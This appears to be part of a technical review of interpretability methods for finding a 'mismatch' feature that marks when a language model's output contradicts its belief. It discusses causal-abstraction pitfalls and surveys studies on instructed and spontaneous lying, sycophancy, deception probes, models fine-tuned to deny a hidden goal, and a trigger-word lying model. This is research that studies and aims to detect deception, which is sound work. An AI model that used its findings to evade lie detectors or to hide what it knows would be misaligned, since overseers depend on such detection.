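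An anomaly signal might be part of a more specific computation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that anomaly detection can be the first stage of a process in which a model represents its own internal state and then regulates what it reports. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replacing words in a model's answer made the following text more surprising to all 19 models, but almost none reported tampering, so a mismatch report needs more than surprise. The feature that an experimenter finds could still be the surprise part of the process.

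The eight-cell design with prefilled answers stops a linear probe from using surprise as a substitute for mismatch. A swap can test directly whether the network treats the candidate as surprise. The base run is an ordinary honest answer about the Moon, and the source is one of four runs about poverty:

| Source run | Report if the candidate is mismatch | Report if the candidate is surprise |
|---|---|---|
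| Expected true answer | No conflict | No conflict |
| Unexpected true answer | No conflict | Conflict |
| Expected false answer | Conflict | No conflict |
| Unexpected false answer | Conflict | Conflict |

The second and third rows separate the two explanations. An expected false answer is one that the model was about to give anyway, as in the campaign leaflet. To produce an unexpected true answer, the experimenter can prefill the truth when the model was about to lie. Some of the unexpected true answers should be unexpected for other reasons, such as an archaic phrase or an unlikely choice of fact. Otherwise they would all conflict with a plan to lie, and a feature that tracks this conflict would look like one that tracks surprise.

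The experimenter can measure how unexpected an answer is by summing −log *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. The unexpected true answers should score at least as high as the unexpected false ones. Otherwise, a surprise feature might fail to trigger a report in the second row and be mistaken for a mismatch feature.

An intervention can make the activations unusual while the text stays ordinary, so surprise about words does not cover every anomaly. When patching a belief, the experimenter can add a comparison like that of Singh and colleagues. One patch reverses the belief that the reply is about, and another, equally large, reverses an unrelated belief, such as whether the Moon is larger than the Earth. Both disturb the network, but only the first changes whether the reply about poverty matches what the model takes to be true. A feature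 that detects anomalies in general should respond to both patches and fail the sign-reversal test.

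## When the intervention itself produces the result

A swap leaves the network with a combination of activations that no single input produced. If the report then changes as predicted, the candidate may be the variable the network normally uses, or the swap may have activated a pathway the network never uses on ordinary text. The risk of activating such a pathway is greatest with DAS, which looks for any subspace whose swap gives the predicted answer.

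### Disconnected and dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden units are *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*, and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

- *h*₁ is disconnected. It varies with the input, but it has no effect on the output.
- *h*₂ is dormant. It is zero for every input, although any other value would change the output.
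- *h*₃ carries the input to the output.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, and swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mix of the disconnected and dormant units. The source's value along this direction is 4/√2 higher than the base's, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base's hidden state of (1, 0, 1). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. But *h*₃ is still 1, and the output changed only because the difference in *h*₁ moved *h*₂ to a value that no input gives it. Swapping *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone leaves the output at 1.

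A mismatch candidate could work in the same way. Trained models seem to contain decodable XORs with no obvious use, such as the one Marks found for "Alice" and "not". Suppose one direction has the value *m* on every reply, but no later layer uses it. Suppose also that a second, dormant direction never varies on ordinary text, but increasing it would make the model more likely to report a conflict. A swap along the sum of the two directions changes the dormant one by (*m*′ − *m*)/2. This is +1 when only the source has a mismatch, −1 when only the base has one, and 0 when both or neither do.

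If the push is strong enough, the report fits the mismatch prediction in all sixteen pairs. The candidate can't be split into belief and output, and swapping it doesn't change the belief. The candidate also seems to mediate the effect of a belief patch, because holding it at its old value pushes the dormant direction towards "no conflict". It could therefore pass every swap test described so far without being part of the network's normal computation.

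### The effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John, in which the right answer is the name that occurs only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP of layer 8 (the part of the layer that processes each token separately) sits between these two groups of heads, and earlier work had found that it contributed little.

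The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name order in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after it. They then swapped the activations' components along each direction between sentences that introduce the two names in opposite orders, which should give the wrong name the higher logit. The table shows the percentage of the right name's logit advantage that each swap removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

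| What they swapped | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

Swapping the MLP activation along a single direction removed nearly half of the advantage, although swapping the whole activation slightly increased it. The MLP's output weights compress 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Most of the learned direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part that lay in those dimensions. They also removed the part of the residual-stream direction that the three main name-copying heads can't read, and its effect changed little.

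Makelov and colleagues measured all this on names and sentence templates that DAS had not seen in training, so testing on held-out contents would not have exposed the MLP direction. In another experiment, they used an MLP with random weights to calculate the effect of the swap and added that effect to the real MLP's output. DAS found an even stronger direction in this setup. The result apparently depends on where the MLP sits, since any MLP between the heads that write a signal and the heads that read it can pass on a decodable copy.

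They recommend searching the residual stream instead, because everything computed at a token has to pass through it. They also looked for the source of the signal and found that only the heads in layers 7 and 8 contributed differently to the residual direction when the name order changed. The equivalent check for a candidate mismatch feature is to find which components write it to the residual stream during an ordinary lie.

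### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, dispute both the evidence and the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that swapping the MLP direction changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The logit measure can also make a trivial change look large. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead over the wrong name shrinks by about half, but the model's prediction stays the same.

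Makelov and colleagues used logits because several heads write the signal together, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself. But the same measure gave −8% for the whole layer, and that contrast still needs explaining.

The second objection is that the removal test can rank the wrong direction above the right one. In the three-unit network, *h*₃ is the right direction, but the output weights (0, 2, 1) cancel any change along (0, −1, 2), so part of *h*₃ counts as disconnected too. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation leaves the mixed direction with 40%. Rescaling what remains to unit length doesn't help, because both directions then become (0, 2, 1)/√5 and keep their full effect. The test favors *h*₃ only if the experimenter removes only the unit *h*₁, which eliminates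 the mixed direction's effect without reducing that of *h*₃.

Wu and colleagues conclude that these directions simply reflect the geometry of a network's representations. Makelov and colleagues concede that, after a rotation of the hidden units, the mixed direction plays the role of *h*₃, but they argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix components with different functions.

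The word "illusion" may not matter much for mismatch. The claim being tested is that later layers use the variable when the model lies in the ordinary way, and a route that is inactive in every ordinary lie doesn't support that claim.

Wu and colleagues criticise another experiment, in which the researchers trained and tested a direction on one pair of facts. Such a direction might only make the model return the source's answer. A candidate mismatch feature trained on a single pair of poverty leaflets would have the same weakness.

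### How the training objective inflates an effect

The MLP result is an extreme case of a common pattern, in which the intervention itself produces the result. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned directions with whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation vector at the same point in the network. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on from that point.

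Let **Δ** be the difference between the source and base activations, and **g** the gradient of the source answer's logit advantage. For small changes, a swap along a unit vector **d** has the effect (**g**·**d**)(**d**·**Δ**). Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to **g**·**Δ**, the effect of whole-state patching. So one direction can have a larger effect than whole-state patching only if the combined effect of the other directions is negative.

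If **Δ** = (1, 0) and **g** = (1, 1), patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching only the direction halfway between the two vectors has an effect of 1.207, and patching only the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. If **g** = (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. The halfway direction is again a mix of a disconnected direction and a dormant one.

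DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, so it favors directions that push the answer further than the network itself would. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first intervened on the last token's state after the final layer, where patching the whole state reproduces the source's answer exactly and so gives the true effect. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where any direction could, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, to a squared error aimed at the true effect, the median result was within 3.0% of it.

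They also mapped six small models layer by layer. Learned directions had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the answer even though whole-state patching had no detectable positive effect. Most of those changes were small, with a median size of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

Patching a learned direction can change a network's answer more than patching the whole state. In one film review, at the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, whole-state patching moved the answer by 9% of the full effect, while patching the learned direction moved it by 86%. Freezing the later attention weights at their values from the base run reduced the 86% to 9%, which shows that the direction had worked mainly by making later tokens attend more to that word.

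The whole state also carries other differences between the two sentences, and those differences could be pulling the answer back. In a set of tasks on grammatical number, the original sentences differed in both the noun and its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that differed only in number, and the excess was about the same.

They propose three steps for anyone reporting a learned effect:

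1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place. Also measure what the place adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence, and use whichever is larger.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference, and don't count any excess as extra evidence about the place.
3. If the reference isn't above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

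They also recommend freezing attention to see how much of the effect depends on it. The full check takes at most five patched runs per test pair.

Comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole activation vector doesn't establish whether the direction is right. Makelov and colleagues validated a residual-stream direction in GPT-2 in several ways, and patching it had a larger effect than patching the whole vector. The mixed direction in the three-unit network is wrong, yet patching it has exactly the same effect as copying the whole layer.

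For a mismatch feature, the reference should come from two runs on the same topic, because copying a whole state from a run about the Moon would also copy information about the Moon. The experimenter should compare logits as well as interchange intervention accuracy, because two swaps can both have perfect accuracy but differ greatly in how strongly they affect the logits.

### Maps that can compute the XOR themselves

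DAS requires the map from activations to variables to be a rotation, but the general definition of causal abstraction does not. An experimenter could use any invertible function, which matters if the network stores a variable nonlinearly.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task, so the test cannot show which algorithm the network uses. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that each layer retains enough information to identify the input, that each layer can still lead to any output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

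The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but the researchers also managed to train one on the equality task of Geiger and colleagues. With rotations, accuracy for the equality variables fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network had mostly finished using them. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the variables no longer seemed to be confined to the earlier layers. The most complex map reached over 80% even on a network with random weights.

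On the task about Mary and John, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters at every stage of training, including before training began. Maps also fitted models too small ever to learn the task. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only once the large model had finished training.

A flexible map can create a mismatch variable. Suppose the network holds only a bundle, with belief *b* and output *o* on separate directions, and later layers compare their signs. The experimenter's map turns (*b*, *o*) into (*b*, *m*), where *m* = −*b·o*. The map is invertible because *o* = −*b·m*.

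Swapping the second coordinate changes the state to (*b*, *m*′), which the inverse map converts to a belief of *b* and an output of −*b·m*′. The later layers then compute a mismatch of −*b·*(−*b·m*′) = *m*′, which is correct in all sixteen pairs. The map calculated *m*, which the network never contained, and the swap worked by changing the stored output. Because *b* stays the same, the candidate would also pass the question about the poverty rate. Asking what the leaflet claimed might expose it, unless the model rereads the text.

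No single direction in the plane of *b* and *o* can produce a mismatch in both of the following swaps. In the base run, belief and output are both positive, (1, 1), and we swap along a unit vector (*c*, *s*). A source that differs only in output gives (1 − 2*cs*, 1 − 2*s*²), and a source that differs only in belief gives (1 − 2*c*², 1 − 2*cs*). Both results should be mismatches, so the two numbers in each pair need opposite signs. But 2*cs* is never more than *c*² + *s*² = 1, so 1 − 2*cs* can't be negative. The other number in each pair would have to be negative, which requires both *s*² and *c*² to exceed ½. This is impossible because they add up to 1.

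A mismatch claim has to include the complexity of its map. If a rotation followed by a swap of one dimension gives 95% accuracy, that is evidence about the network, whereas the same accuracy from an eight-layer map may be due more to the map. The claim should specify the type of map, its depth and width, and the number of dimensions swapped. Reporting accuracy for a range of maps, starting with the simplest, is also useful.

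Negative results can also depend on the map. Sutter and colleagues got only about 50% accuracy when they looked for the identity of the first object in the equality task, even with a nonlinear map. But further experiments suggested that the layer does encode the identity and that the map was too small to use it. Likewise, if an experimenter can't split a mismatch candidate into belief and output, that shows only that the maps they tried couldn't do it.

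There is no agreed rule for how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that rotations are more informative, since a rotation's accuracy rises as the network learns the task, but say they can't justify this formally. Testing a map on new inputs offers some protection. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

### Unusual activations and backup copies

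In the three-unit network, every state that an input produces has the form (*x*, 0, *x*), so no input produces the swapped state, (3, 2, 1). Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Grant and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of departure from ordinary states: harmless ones, which do not affect behaviour, and pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways.

The size of an edit doesn't show whether the intervention itself produced the result. A swap along one direction never changes the activations by more than the full difference between the two runs, so even a pernicious edit can look small. The next component's response is more informative. Makelov and colleagues projected the MLP's output onto the direction that the name-copying heads read. In ordinary runs, the two name orders differed only slightly along this direction. After the swap, they differed strongly, with the opposite sign. In a mismatch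 experiment, the values after the swap should look like those in ordinary runs that contain a mismatch.

Backup copies cause the opposite error, in which a real feature seems to do nothing. If the network stores mismatch at several tokens of the reply, swapping it at one of them may not change the report. The control, patching the whole state at that token, may not change the report either, and the experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that state. Tanyel and Ayvaz's reference allows for one other part of the sentence, but they acknowledge that it misses effects that need three or more parts together. The experimenter can swap mismatch at all the reply's tokens at once. They can also disable known copies before repeating the test, as in Gong and colleagues' work on backup heads.

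Whole-state patching could also miss two subspaces that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues thought this explanation for the −8% was unlikely, partly because it would have to apply to nearly every MLP between two communicating components.

### Controls

| Possible failure | Control | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The swap activates a dormant route | Remove the part of the candidate that later layers can't read, and swap again | The report no longer changes |
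| Training has inflated the effect | Whole-state patching at the same tokens, between runs on one topic | The candidate shifts the report's logits further than the whole state does |
| The map computes mismatch itself | Fit the same type of map to an untrained copy of the network | Accuracy is nearly as high as in the trained network |
| The map fits individual examples | Test on topics that were not used in training | Accuracy falls towards 50% |
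| Any disturbance changes the report | Swap along matched random directions | The report changes about as often |
| Backup copies hide a real feature | Swap or disable all known copies together | An effect appears that no single swap produced |

The random directions need to be matched carefully to the candidate direction. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, a random direction contains on average only 1/768 of the squared difference between two runs. Swapping along it changes almost nothing, so any candidate would seem effective by comparison. The experimenter can scale the random edit up to the length of the candidate edit, or choose random directions from among those along which ordinary runs differ.

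An untrained network can't hold a belief about the poverty rate, so the experimenter has to take the labels from the trained model and compare the logits of "yes" and "no". If a map succeeds on the untrained network, it has probably learned which statements go with which labels, and it should fail on new topics. If it also succeeds on new topics, that would suggest that the labels can be predicted from the wording.

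Another option is to train the candidate on arbitrary labels and subtract the score it reaches. CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating grammatical features, reports this difference. In its results, DAS has a higher raw score than whole-state patching at every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz find that, after the subtraction, DAS is ahead on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models.

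## What interventions on lying language models have shown so far

Researchers can make language models lie less or more by editing their activations. This doesn't establish a mismatch feature, because a network can produce a lie without afterwards representing that it did. Suppose an instruction to lie turns an internal switch *s* from −1 to +1, and the network computes its output from its belief *b* as *o* = −*s·b*. Then the mismatch *m* = −*b·o* equals *s* in every run. But the switch causes the output, whereas a mismatch variable depends on it. Flipping the switch before the reply therefore changes the output, while flipping a mismatch variable after the reply should leave the output unchanged and change only the model's later report about it.

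Prefilling the reply separates the mismatch from the switch, because the experimenter's words then determine the mismatch regardless of the switch. Researchers have so far mostly let the model write its own reply and then scored that reply rather than a later report. None of the studies below therefore rules out separate readouts, a bundle or a mismatch variable. They differ in how close they come to doing so and in what else could explain their results.

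### Interrupting a lie before the reply

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct factual questions either plainly or with an instruction to lie, such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" The chat software inserts formatting tokens after the question to mark the start of the model's turn. The researchers decoded the intermediate layers' outputs at these tokens as if they came from the final layer, and found candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" before the model had written anything.

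They then disabled parts of the network on 200 examples and scored the answers: 9 for a convincing lie, 6 for a weaker one, 3 for gibberish and 0 for the truth. Zeroing the MLPs at the formatting tokens, five layers at a time, sharply lowered the score within roughly the first 15 layers, and the model often went back to telling the truth. Blocking attention from these tokens to the subject of the question ("Australia") had the most effect around layer 10, and blocking attention to the words that requested a lie did so around layers 11 and 12. Around layer 13, the result moved to the last token before the reply. The same interventions did not produce this pattern on plain questions.

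Huan and colleagues reduced a model's lying to the rate of ordinary errors by zeroing 12 of its 1,024 attention heads. They selected the heads one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced lying the most. When the model was instructed to lie, steering layers 10 to 15 toward honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to zero.

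Blocking attention to the word "lie" is much like deleting the word from the prompt, so the lie would disappear under any of the three hypotheses. The heads might carry the instruction, or they might select the wrong answer. Plain questions are a poor control because they contain no instruction. A question about Australia's largest city would be better, since "Sydney" would be the truthful answer.

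The study also covers only two of the four belief–output cells. If the proposition is whatever the reply asserts, the model always affirms it, whether it believes or disbelieves it. Mismatch is then the same as the answer being false.

Yang and colleagues came closer to a causal test of a mismatch feature. Their model judged true and false statements, and when it followed instructions, its answers covered all four combinations of true or false belief and true or false output. They replaced the outputs of attention heads in honest runs with the average outputs from lying runs, using 20 lying prompts and up to 100 examples for each. Patching most heads individually had little effect. Patching a handful of middle-layer heads together produced most of the shift towards the lie, while patching the same number of random heads produced almost none. The patch also turned the direction from false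 to true statements in the model's activations away from its orientation in honest runs, as happens when the model is told to lie.

If the average covers equal numbers of true and false statements, the contributions of belief and output cancel. The patch then carries the same signal into every honest run, and this signal reverses a "True" answer as readily as a "False" one, as a lie switch would. The switch may not be specific to lying, since Yang and colleagues found the same rotation when a model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint. They say the rotation and the lie seem to have a common cause, but don't claim that the rotation causes the lie.

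In these data, every mismatch also comes with an instruction to lie, which is the confound that Jayabahu quantified.

### Steering lies that nobody requested

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) largely avoids that confound. Each system prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a scenario and a fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. Under an incentive, the model sometimes deceived and sometimes didn't, so honest and deceptive replies came from the same kind of prompt. GPT-4.1 mini labeled these replies as honest or deceptive.

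Luikham computed one direction for spontaneous deception and one for instructed deception by subtracting the average activations for honest replies from those for deceptive ones, then steered layers 19 to 32 with each. Each direction also affected deception in the other setting. On prompts that ordered a fabrication, the spontaneous direction lowered the judge's deception score from 92.8 out of 100 to 37.8, and the instructed direction lowered it to 6.9. The instructed direction could also raise the score for spontaneous fabrication from 6.2 to 84.8.

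Spontaneous fabrication was rare, so Luikham separately analyzed the 29 scenarios where the model had fabricated something before any steering. Subtracting the instructed direction made 28 of the replies honest (96.55%), and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 25 honest (86.2%). Steering with six random directions of the same strength also made 35% honest on average. Any disturbance may interrupt a lie, and some replies chosen for their high scores would probably have scored lower on a second attempt anyway. The effect specific to the two directions is therefore closer to 51 to 62 percentage points, which is still large.

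The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The state at that token can't reflect a conflict with the model's output, although it could reflect a plan. Probing for spontaneous deception gave a balanced accuracy of 53.0% at that token, barely above chance, and 93.4% on the tokens of the reply. A mismatch feature should appear in the reply, but a feature for false sentences could also explain the higher accuracy there.

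All three hypotheses remain possible because the directions might only change how candid the model is. The fabrications again fill only the two cells in which the model affirms something. In the other half of the data, the model deceives by omission, which doesn't require asserting anything false. The prompt also states the relevant fact, so the model could detect a fabrication by comparing two pieces of text.

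### Recognising an error and agreeing with it

Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken view, can also produce a mismatch without an instruction to lie. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked whether sycophantic models fail to detect the mistake or detect it and agree anyway. Pandey measured how much each attention head's contribution to the residual stream differed between wrong and right user opinions, then repeated the measurement with isolated true and false statements about different facts. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, between 40% and 87% of the most important heads were the same for both tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 were the same.

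Pandey calls the second contrast "lying", in what the paper describes as a mechanistic sense, but the model only reads a true or false statement and does not lie. Earlier researchers used the same contrast to find truth directions. The sycophancy contrast also uses the last token of the prompt, before the model has agreed or disagreed. Both contrasts therefore test for a belief feature. The heads they share are good evidence that the model represents the user's claim as wrong, but not that it represents its own agreement as conflicting with that belief.

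Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. Accuracy also changed little in Qwen2.5-32B, from 68.5% to 67.5%. It stayed at 50% in Qwen3-8B, but we can learn little from this because 50% is chance for a true-or-false judgement. Pandey concludes that the circuit controls deference rather than knowledge.

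If so, the model must be able to judge statements without these heads, perhaps from another copy of the belief. The heads may instead do something like a mismatch check. The network might compare its belief with the agreement it is about to express and hold back when they conflict, so silencing the comparison would let the agreement through. An experimenter could test this by pushing the model to contradict users who are right, a condition missing from the sycophancy data. A mismatch check should restrain these false denials too, whereas a signal that only marks the user's claim as wrong should not.

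Pandey also used path patching, which changes one connection between components at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy and on judging statements were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.993). The correlations stayed above 0.97 on the 216 connections that could also be compared with instructed lying, where the model itself states falsehoods. But the heads overlapped less in that comparison. Only 6 of Gemma-2-2B's top 15 sycophancy heads were also among its top 15 for instructed lying, although Qwen3-8B shared 25 of 34.

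Behaviors can share heads without sharing a feature. When models agreed with users on matters of opinion, where no answer is correct, they used many of the same heads but wrote to a nearly perpendicular direction (absolute cosine similarity below 0.14).

### The same denial, true and false

A lie detector can respond to the wording of a lie instead of to the lying itself. To prevent this, *The Geometry of Lies* compares lies and honest answers with the same wording. The data come from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open models. In one part, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. Sometimes it replies "I do not know the answer" although other tests show that it does. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this part gave 78 lies and 112 honest denials in identical words.

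The researchers first built directions from role-play by subtracting the activations of honest characters from those of deceptive ones. These directions ranked lies well across much of the benchmark. On the identical denials, however, three of them scored AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.721 with Llama, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733. The role-play directions mostly tracked the words of a denial.

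The researchers then built a knowledge direction without using any lies. They took 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private, unrecorded details of real places. They prefilled the same denials after both kinds of question and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. The table gives this direction's AUROC for separating lies from identically worded honest denials, along with the upper end of the range for random directions.

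| Model | Knowledge direction | Random directions, upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction worked on Llama and Mistral, narrowly on Qwen, and not on Gemma. The Gemma result is based on only 34 lies, and in that test only the opening sentence was the same. The positive results may partly reflect the fact that the lies and the honest denials answer different questions. An ordinary supervised probe did about as well as the direction on Llama (0.779).

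Using the same words in every reply rules out wording as an explanation, but it also fixes the output. Suppose the proposition is "I know the answer", with *b* = +1 if the model represents itself as knowing. Every reply denies the proposition, so *o* = −1 and *m* = −*b·o* = *b*. A feature that tracks only knowledge would therefore separate the lies from the honest denials as well as a mismatch feature could. The comparison lacks a condition that prefills "I know the answer" after the same questions. That claim would be false for the unanswerable questions, so a mismatch feature should reverse while a knowledge feature should not.

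Results on the full dataset, which contains a third cell, count somewhat against mismatch. Most of the honest replies in this dataset claim knowledge that the model has. They share a belief with the lies but differ in output, so a mismatch direction should distinguish them easily. The knowledge direction scored 0.865 on the full data, but only 0.349 after the researchers removed its component along a direction for the wording of denials. One would expect this drop if the knowledge direction mixed knowledge and wording. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the wording direction was the difference between prefilled denials and prefilled claims, which would itself include some mismatch if the questions behind it were mostly answerable.

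The main steering test used 27 role-play scenarios in which Llama had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. An AI assistant graded one answer per scenario for disclosure. Adding a role-play direction cut the average score from 0.48 to 0.20, while with two random directions it was 0.48 and 0.52. The steered answers sounded like the deceptive characters, so the direction may have lowered disclosure by making Llama imitate their style.

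Two small runs with the knowledge direction are more relevant. Subtracting the direction made Llama deny knowing the answers to the hazardous questions, although it still gave those answers on a separate check. Denials rose from 5% to 70%, and to 17 of 20 at twice the strength, whereas random directions added at most 10 percentage points at the lower strength. The direction apparently affects what the model says about its knowledge without removing the knowledge. Adding it had no usable effect, and steering had no effect at all on general-knowledge questions. The false denials would have been ideal for testing whether the steered model would afterwards admit that its denial was untrue, which is the main question here.

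The other run used a version of Llama fine-tuned to know a user's gender and deny knowing it. Steering with the knowledge direction made the model reveal the gender more often than steering with one random direction did. But this happened whether the researchers added or subtracted the knowledge direction, which looks more like disruption than control. As a detector, the knowledge direction narrowly beat random directions on this model (0.861 against 0.824) but failed on the equivalent Mistral model (0.440 against 0.765).

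In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger detection result with the same limitation. They used two fine-tuned models that deny having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. Their probe distinguished the two models' activations with an AUROC of 0.995. Because the output is again always a denial, the probe could separate the models by detecting only the goal. The probe was also a small transformer, so it could have computed a relation between belief and output itself.

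### The same wrong answer, with and without the truth

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, fixed the output in a different way. Using GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and medium (345 million), Nyoma trained one model to answer questions correctly unless the word "TRIGGER" appeared, and then to answer wrongly. A second model, the naive liar, learned only the wrong answers. When both models give the same wrong answer, the first supposedly has a correct belief that the second lacks. Like a belief patch, this reverses the belief while the output stays fixed, but it does so by training instead of by editing activations.

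Nyoma compared the models by residual rank, which measures how much of a run's activations falls outside their eight main directions. Residual rank is 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈)/Σσᵢ, where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the activation matrix, from largest to smallest. In GPT-2 small, it averaged 0.165 for the triggered lies, 0.077 for the naive liar's identical answers and 0.076 for correct answers. Nyoma interprets the difference as a conflict between the model's knowledge and its output.

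The control is a good idea, but the trigger undermines it. Only the lying runs contain the extra word, and residual rank depends on the length of the text. A run of eight tokens or fewer would score exactly zero, so one more token can change the score a lot when the question is short. The two conditions without the trigger have almost the same residual rank, even though one gives right answers and the other wrong ones. A simple check would be to train a third model that answers wrongly by default and correctly after the trigger. If residual rank tracks conflict, this model should have a higher residual rank without the trigger.

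The naive liar's beliefs are also uncertain. GPT-2 may have learned some of the facts before fine-tuning, in which case the naive liar has a mismatch too. If it hadn't, the two models still differ in their training. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that linear probes easily detect the effect of training on wrong answers in most of the architectures tested. It warns that this is easier than detecting a model that still represents the right answer while giving a wrong one.

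Nyoma also tested chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and no special training. Lies told in role-play had a higher residual rank than honest answers for every fact tested. Padding the honest prompts to the same length reduced the gap in Qwen2.5-1.5B but did not close it (0.179 against 0.238). However, the padding repeated one neutral word, which adds length but not much variety.

A linear probe trained on lies about geography also perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. All these lies shared one role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. The average AUROC was 0.821 when both the lie format and the model family changed, so the template probably doesn't fully explain the results.

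Nyoma tried to steer Qwen2.5-1.5B by adding the average difference between its lying and honest activations to honest runs. None of the eight answers became a plausible falsehood, and subtracting the difference from eight lying runs restored no true answers. A looser criterion had counted all eight steered honest runs as successes, but some of their answers were nonsense, such as "Snowfall" for Everest. Nyoma concludes that deception can be detected in these models' activations but not controlled by steering them.

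Eight facts and one small model are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as Luikham and Huan and colleagues steered larger models successfully. The failure is consistent with Tiwari and colleagues' finding that a good probe need not identify the features that drive an answer. But it is almost no evidence about mismatch, because adding a variable that records a conflict to an honest run should not create a conflict. Adding it should change the answer to a follow-up question, but Nyoma's test did not include one. Residual rank itself can't be swapped between runs either, because it is a single number that summarises the whole matrix.

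### The designs compared

| Study | Cells of belief and output | Intervention | Outcome | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Two, with only affirmations | Disabling MLPs, attention and heads; steering | Whether the reply is a lie | The instruction, or the choice of a wrong answer |
| Yang and colleagues | Four, but every mismatch follows an instruction to lie | Patching attention heads | "True" and "False" logits | A switch that reverses answers |
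| Luikham | Two, with only affirmations, plus omissions | Steering | A judge's deception score | A disposition to be candid |
| Pandey | Three, without false denials | Silencing heads and patching connections | Agreement with the user | Belief about the user's claim |
| *The Geometry of Lies* | Two when the words are fixed, three in the full data | Steering | Disclosure and denials of knowledge | Speaking style, and knowledge |
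| Nyoma | Two, with only affirmations | Training a control model; steering | Residual rank, and whether the answer changed | The trigger or the template |

A search up to December 2026 found no study that fills all four cells, changes the belief while the words stay fixed, and then measures the model's report. Some studies have parts of this design. *Telling FIBS* follows honest and deceptive answers with questions such as "Did you answer accurately?" and pairs each question with both a true and a false reply, but uses these data only to train probes. Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) covers every combination of whether a simulated trader made an illegal trade and whether the model favours admitting to one, including confessing to a trade that never happened. Its experiments concern the model's preferences between replies, not an internal record of a conflict.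 *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) intervenes on activations, but the beliefs involved are ones the model attributes to characters in a story.

### The smallest missing experiment

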